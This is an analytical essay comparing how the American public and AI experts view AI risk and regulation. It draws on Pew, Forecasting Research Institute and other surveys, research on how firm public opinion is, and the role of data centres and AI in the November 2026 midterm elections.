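Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. The adults belonged to a probability panel and answered in August 2024. To find the experts, Pew listed the people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. It emailed only those who lived in the United States, to make the two groups easier to compare. About 12% of the people on its list completed the survey, most of them probably in October.

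The conferences included technical meetings such as NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI & Big Data Expo, and meetings on ethics and government policy. Pew's "experts" are therefore a more varied group than the published researchers whom AI Impacts surveys.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
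| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| More concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, yet almost equally likely to worry about too little regulation. Someone can expect a technology to do a lot of good and still want rules for it. Experts were also slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information, and 61% of them expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public.

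The two-point difference on regulation could easily be due to chance. But the groups differed slightly more in the full results from Pew Research Center (2025), where 28% of experts and 21% of the public were more concerned that the government would go too far, and 16% of experts and 21% of the public were unsure. Among people who chose a side, 67% of experts and 73% of the public were more concerned about too little regulation.

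Pew asked what people feared the government would do, so their answers depend on what they expected from it. An expert who wanted one modest reporting rule but expected Congress to pass nothing could say the government would not go far enough, and so could a member of the public who wanted to ban chatbots. The question was also about regulating the "use" of AI, and did not mention frontier AI or rules on how companies develop AI. The answers show that both groups leaned towards more regulation than they expected to get, but the two groups may have wanted different rules.

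*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a Pew chapter by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), reports that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Similarly, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Pew came closest to measuring opinion on catastrophic risk when it asked about "major harm to humans". The public was more likely than experts to expect such harm, and 46% of experts called it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. But Pew didn't define major harm, which could include a wave of fraud, so the 15-point gap in the table doesn't show how much the two groups differ in their fear of extinction.

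### Regulating AI that might have experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It asked both groups more directly about government action, but the questions concerned AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that could perceive the world from their own point of view or feel pleasure and pain. The researchers had published at the same six venues that AI Impacts used for its 2023 survey, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation answered. The adults came from Prolific, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

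Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The public was significantly more supportive of government restrictions, including regulation and bans, than researchers were:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
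| Governments should never regulate it | 70% disagree | 78% disagree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% agree | 68% agree |

Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. Researchers opposed never regulating at least as firmly as the public did, but they were evenly divided about starting now. Since 78% of them opposed never regulating and 40% opposed regulating now, at least about 18% must have opposed both, and presumably wanted rules later. Waiting makes sense if there is nothing to regulate yet, and the median researcher saw only a 1% chance that any AI system already had experiences, compared with 5% for the median member of the public.

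The groups' forecasts were also similar. The median researcher gave a 70% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and the median member of the public gave 60%. The public's stronger support for regulation therefore can't come from a greater belief that such AI is coming. It may have more to do with danger, because 59% of the public and 46% of researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

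These answers are weak evidence of how people view rules against catastrophes. People might want regulation to protect humans from AI, to protect AI from cruelty, or because they generally prefer caution, and the survey could not separate these motives. A researcher who thinks it is too early to regulate machine feelings might strongly support testing whether current models can help people make bioweapons. The statement about safeguards didn't specify which risks they would prevent or who was at risk. The survey is useful mainly as a warning that experts and the public may agree on regulation in general, as in Pew's results, but not on a particular proposal.

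Some of the gap may also come from people's tendency to agree with survey statements, if it is stronger among the public than among researchers. That can't be the main reason, because 70% of the public also disagreed with never regulating. Nationality could matter too, since the researchers came from several countries and the public sample was American.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

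Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked monthly questions of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to resemble the American population.

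In the first three rounds, the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts the institute compared, and more progress on 21%. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, while the public gave 43%. Together with Pew's results, this suggests that the public's worry doesn't come from expecting faster progress than experts expect. People may instead expect to gain less from whatever progress occurs. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts and 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally.

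In November 2025 the institute corrected one of its most striking early findings. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. But the institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. Readers, including the blogger titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. In the corrected report, the finding is that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

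Two experts could both answer 23%, and so count the same in the published average, while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. The first believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't. The second puts the chance at only 5%. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, but 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. Her forecast is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, which is also 23%.

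Asking about the panel's future opinion means nobody has to define "rapid progress" precisely enough for a judge to rule on it. But the answers then reflect beliefs about other people as well as about AI, and experts and the public may differ on both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's ninth round, in 2026, asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely a catastrophe was to kill more than 10% of the world's population, and how likely AI was to cause one directly. That threshold is much clearer than Pew's "major harm", and it excludes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, which AI Impacts includes in its question. The same round asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether respondents would support such a restriction.

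The round before it, in April and May, covered AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, which Pew had also asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters had come to expect a bigger impact from AI. This doesn't mean that experts had become more optimistic since Pew surveyed them, because a bigger impact could be good or bad.

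### Knowledge, stake, gender and selection

In Pew's survey, 97% of experts had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 28% of the public, and nearly all had used one, compared with about a third of the public. People who like a technology are more likely to study and use it, so the surveys can't show whether knowledge made experts less concerned. If knowledge does mostly reduce concern, the public's concern might fade as AI becomes familiar. The public's uncertainty explains little of the gap in optimism. With respondents who were unsure about AI's impact on the country excluded, 60% of experts and 20% of the public expected it to be positive, about the same gap as when they are included.

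Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee better forecasts about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. This means that specialists' forecasts about AI don't deserve automatic deference, but it doesn't show that the public forecasts as well as experts, because superforecasters are unusually good at prediction.

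Experts also have more to gain from AI than the public does, and the clearest sign of self-interest in Pew's results is that their confidence in companies differed by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for private businesses. General optimism differed less, with 63% of experts in business and 55% of those at universities expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country. University experts were still far more hopeful than the public, but their careers depend on AI too.

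LEAP shows even less difference between professions. When the institute compared forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, close to the number expected by chance. People with a financial stake in AI may therefore expect about the same progress as other experts but trust AI companies more.

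Gender accounts for a small part of the gap in optimism. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men, 36% of women and 56% overall expected a positive impact on the country, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would be about 50%, still 33 points above the public's. Among women in the general public, 12% expected a positive impact, a third of the share among female experts.

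Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out. Pew had no reliable profile of the AI profession to weight its experts against, and it warns that their answers represent only those who responded. After few people replied at first, Pew rewrote its invitations to stress the importance of the topic, which may have attracted experts with strong views. The public sample had a lower response rate (3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out), but Pew could weight it to match the population.

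Non-response is unlikely to have created the whole gap in optimism. For experts to be no more optimistic than the public, only about 12% of those who didn't reply would have to expect a positive impact, compared with 56% of those who did. Non-response could more easily have created the apparent agreement on regulation. If 46% of the experts who didn't reply were more worried about too little regulation, compared with 56% of those who did, the true figure for experts would be about 47%, and the public would be clearly more in favour of regulation than experts.

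The choice of conferences could have a similar effect. Researchers who study fairness or government policy probably want more regulation than people who sell AI products, so Pew's figure depends on how many of each it surveyed. The survey on subjective experience recruited researchers only from technical venues, which may be one reason they were less keen on regulation than Pew's experts, though the subject and wording were also very different.

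## How firm public opinion is and how much it weighs with voters

A poll can accurately record someone's answer without showing whether they would give it again next month, keep it after hearing an objection, or vote for a candidate because of it. Legislators need to know whether support will last and affect votes before deciding how hard to push for rules on frontier AI, because opponents will campaign against the rules and voters may have moved on to other subjects by the next election.

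### Opinions made up on the spot

In the 1960s the American political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that had interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many switched sides between interviews. Their answers matched about as well after four years as after two, whereas gradual changes of mind should have made them match less well over the longer gap. Converse concluded that a minority had a stable opinion and the rest were answering more or less at random, and he called the random answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, later argued that vague questions could produce much the same pattern even among people with real opinions.

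John Zaller offered a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people hold several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer survey questions with whichever come to mind first. Someone who reads about an AI-designed drug one week and about layoffs the next may give a pollster two different answers without having changed their mind. People get these ideas from politicians, experts and journalists. Those who follow politics closely hear more of these ideas but also reject more of those that clash with their party's position.

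If opinion on AI consists largely of non-attitudes, many people should say "don't know" when a survey offers that option, and a person's answers should change over time for no particular reason. On Zaller's account, answers should shift in a predictable direction depending on what a question or the news has brought to mind. He would also expect one more argument to have the least effect on people who have already heard a lot about AI, and the opinions of the two parties' supporters to diverge once their leaders disagree.

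People answer "don't know" much more often to specific questions than to general ones. Almost all of the Annenberg centre's respondents had a view on whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, but a third didn't know which level of government should take the lead. More people were unsure how they wanted their legislators to vote on SB 1047 than were unsure whether they supported the bill. Most people seem to lean towards more rules, but far fewer have a view on who should do what.

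The size of some majorities also limits how many answers can be random. In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 9% preferred faster AI development to keeping safety rules. People answering at random would have picked faster development half the time, so at most 18% of the sample can have answered that way. But people with no opinion may instead have picked the option that sounded more responsible, which was probably keeping safety rules.

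Totals have also been stable, including the share of voters who tell Ipsos that AI could put humankind's future at risk. But stable totals are weak evidence that individual opinions are firm, because random switching in both directions largely cancels out. The best test is to interview the same people again, as the Annenberg centre did in 2026. It found a 3.4-point rise in the share who said "too little", but that is a net change. Only 4% of respondents could have changed their answer, or 30% could have, with most of the changes offsetting each other.

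Few people claim to know much about AI, and only 28% of the public told Pew in 2024 that they had heard a lot about chatbots. But most heavy users of AI also want more regulation, so inexperience doesn't explain why a majority of people support it.

Zaller's prediction about parties has held up fairly well. Donald Trump's voters were more worried in 2023, but Democrats were more worried by September 2026, when Trump was in office and backing the industry. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) shows a similar split over data centres. Among voters backing Democratic candidates for Congress, 75% disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, compared with 44% of those backing Republicans. Of the Republican group, 14% liked such leaders and 42% neither liked nor disliked them. Zaller would expect roughly this response from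 people who hear their president praise data centres and their neighbours complain about them.

### What arguments do to people's views

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They randomly assigned people to read different news headlines about AI, some of which presented it as a threat to humanity's existence. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, these headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms.

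Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so differences between the groups probably come from what people read. But reading headlines in a survey is brief and artificial, and concern raised that way may fade within days. The experiment also studied individuals, so it can't show whether attention to extinction crowds out other subjects in legislatures and other institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves that question open.

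*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, points out that critics making the institutional version of the distraction argument would have to show that talk of existential risk caused the excitement and investment around AI, when the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They would also have to show that the investment, or the prominence of technology executives in the debate, drew effort away from current harms. The analysis accepts that a warning can cause some distraction when it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present problems.

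*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened when people heard a much longer argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

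About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could fill in an anonymous survey that asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

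| Familiarity before the event | People | Gave a higher range | Gave a lower range | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone matched | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

This fits Zaller's idea that one more argument has less effect on people who have already heard many. The fall among experts comes from two people. More strikingly, 54 of the 89 stayed in the same range after spending an hour on the subject.

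The audience was very unlike the public. Its mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023 on a similar question that didn't assume companies would go unimpeded. Also before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are probably easier to persuade than most, although they also have less room to become more worried.

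The size of the change is uncertain too. Answers were grouped into ranges, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% counted as a 20-point rise. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if many of them left early because they were unconvinced, the true effect was smaller. Respondents rated their earlier familiarity with the topic only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds may have felt they had known little. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and one of the paper's two authors was trying to persuade the audience. Neither survey included a question about a law. The closest question was whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, and strong agreement with that rose from 73% to 85%.

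### Endorsements and deliberation

Campaigners work hard to recruit famous scientists, companies and actors, but there is little experimental evidence that such names change anyone's opinion of AI rules. The closest evidence is from YouGov's 2023 experiment, in which citing technology leaders raised support for a pause by four points, a difference that chance could explain. The joint poll on SB 1047 added new arguments when it named each side's backers, so the effect of the names can't be separated from that of the arguments. A test of the names alone would show randomly assigned groups the same bill, described as backed by scientists, a company, actors or nobody.

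Research on climate change offers an analogy. In many experiments, researchers have told people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this message in 27 countries in a study published in 2024. It substantially raised people's estimates of how many climate scientists agree. It only slightly raised their belief in climate change and their worry about it, and did not directly increase support for public action.

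An accurate message about what AI researchers believe would probably have less effect than one about climate scientists, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus. Their estimates of the danger vary widely, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether AI poses an existential threat at all. The climate experiments also don't show how people react to endorsements from actors or companies. An AI company's endorsement might even reduce support for a bill, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

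A deliberative poll would test opinion more thoroughly than a lecture does. Organisers recruit a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing material, let small groups question experts from both sides, and ask the same questions before and after. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one for Meta in 2023, with participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Its subject was how chatbots should behave, so the results have little bearing on whether people would still support compulsory safety tests or a pause after a weekend of hearing about the drawbacks of each. Citizens' assemblies, which also write recommendations, could test this if organisers gave them a specific bill to consider.

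### Where AI ranks among other issues

Salience, how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, depends heavily on how pollsters measure it. Gallup (2026) telephones a random sample of adults every month and asks what they think is the most important problem facing the country. It offers no list, so an issue counts only if respondents think of it themselves. Other pollsters read out a list and have people rate every item, so respondents can call every issue important without having to choose between them.

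*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation, cites two polls from just before the midterm elections, one by the New York Times and Siena and the other by Gallup. The National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports another by AP-NORC. The last row of this table comes from an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted and some who voted early or by post.

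| What people did | Poll, 2026 | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named the country's most important problem | Gallup, August and September | 1% named computers or technology |
| Chose the most important issue in their vote for Congress | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Rated 11 issues | Gallup, October | AI and data centres came 10th |
| Rated 16 issues | Pew Research Center, autumn | 44% called AI very important (11th) |
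| Rated priorities for the next Congress | AP-NORC, October | About 4 in 10 gave high priority to new AI laws |
| Rated influences on their vote | NBC exit poll, November | 56% called AI and data centres crucial or major |

The 56% and the figure of under 1% are compatible. A voter can care about ten things, including AI, and still name the cost of living when only one answer is allowed. Voters tend to give high ratings when they can rate every issue. The percentages in Pew Research Center's list add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. AI's 44% was below the average of 51%, and the economy got 84%. In Gallup's October ranking, AI placed above only climate change, which 29% of registered voters called extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The economy and healthcare got 50%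 each.

Gallup's open question, by contrast, can understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may answer "unemployment", which won't be counted under technology. An issue can also have political force even if hardly anyone names it first. In July 2026, 1% of Gallup's respondents named abortion and fewer than 0.5% named guns, yet both issues have organised voters who punish politicians for taking the wrong position. In Pew's ratings, AI came within two points of both. It is harder to tell whether AI has a comparable bloc of committed voters, because the share of people who call an issue very important doesn't show how many would change their vote over it.

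AI did better in at least one pre-election poll. The Lithuanian newspaper article *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* (Kauno diena) reports that Emerson's September poll put AI regulation among the leading influences on voters' decisions, alongside the war with Iran, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. AI can rank higher in a poll simply because the pollster left out an issue that matters more to voters.

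Democrats attach more importance to AI than Republicans do. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called it very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. The figures don't show which AI issues voters had in mind, which could have included electricity bills, children's use of chatbots or competition with China. Some voters could even have wanted fewer rules.

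Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey in which senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. They answered before that summer's incidents, but their expectations still matter because politicians respond to what they think voters care about.

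### What people would give up

Slower AI development is an abstract sacrifice, and support for a policy can shrink when it would affect people's daily lives. Almost half of American adults have said in polls that they support a ban on factory farming, although most still eat its products, and replications found support close to 15%. Support for AI rules may hold up better, because a pause on frontier AI would leave people with every product they already use, whereas a ban on factory farming would take away food that most respondents eat. People may also say they oppose factory farming because they feel they ought to, and that pressure is probably weaker for AI.

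In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to give high priority to lowering living costs, twice as many as wanted the same for new AI laws. Voters could give high priority to both, so the poll gives only a rough idea of how they would choose between them. A pollster could test trade-offs by telling random groups that a testing law would add $2, $10 or $50 a month to the price of AI services, or would delay a new medicine by one year or five, and seeing at what price or delay support drops.

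Data centres present voters with a more concrete trade-off. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in its polling earlier that year, more people expected a local data centre to help tax revenue than to hurt it, but large majorities of voters in November opposed having one. They were apparently willing to give up the revenue, though mostly to protect the environment and local resources.

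### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, the day Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures in 10 states, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading late that night, with about a dozen still uncounted.

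These votes are firmer evidence than poll answers because they can change what companies build, but they were about buildings rather than AI safety. Some measures banned data centres, while others paused construction, limited energy use, required a public vote or only advised officials. One of the 41, in Kansas, was about a type of battery storage. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have organised, so the 40 wins out of 41 don't show what people across the country think.

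Most opponents of data centres give reasons that have nothing to do with frontier AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, describes an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers asked people to explain why in their own words, and 28% of answers mentioned damage to the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before any large-scale use. Some people who worry about AI safety may have mentioned water or noise first because those were the local argument, so the share with that worry could be higher than 13%.

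The exit poll has a similar problem. Its question covered AI and data centres together, but Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as a question about data centres alone. They report that 23% of voters called the issue crucial and 33% a major factor, which together make the 56%. CBS News also found that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters, but this is probably not independent confirmation, since American networks have long pooled their exit polling.

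Voters called other issues major factors far more often. Roughly nine in ten said this of government corruption, and roughly nine in ten said it of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's results for voters who had to pick a single issue: 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% healthcare, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These shares add up to 100%, so AI may not have been an option.

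Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted. The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, credited the result partly to Husted's vote for tax breaks for developers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, then stopped issuing data centre permits as opposition grew. His challenger, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and defeated him. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after running partly on a data centre moratorium.

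According to the Cato Institute, 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, almost exactly the national figure. The share should have been higher if the campaigns in those states, where candidates argued about AI most, had made it an unusually powerful issue. National news coverage may still have raised concern by the same amount everywhere.

Democrats also had many other reasons to win. President Trump's approval was 38%, most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, and most thought attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. A separate CBS News (2026) analysis called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on the president. The exit polls fit Yao's view poorly. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre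 in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so opposition alone didn't make them switch parties.

The researchers writing in Talking Points Memo did find a connection between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic. In their August poll, 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The connection held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres may have won Democrats some votes. But people who were angry about their electricity bills could have blamed both data centres and the party in power, and people who already liked a Democratic candidate could have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, as Zaller's account would predict. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to interview the same voters before and after the candidates took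 up the issue.

Nazzaro and Frazin also report that voters rejected candidates backed by the industry. In a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, a Republican with industry money would probably have lost without it too. It would be better to compare those candidates with others from the same party who ran in similar districts without industry backing.
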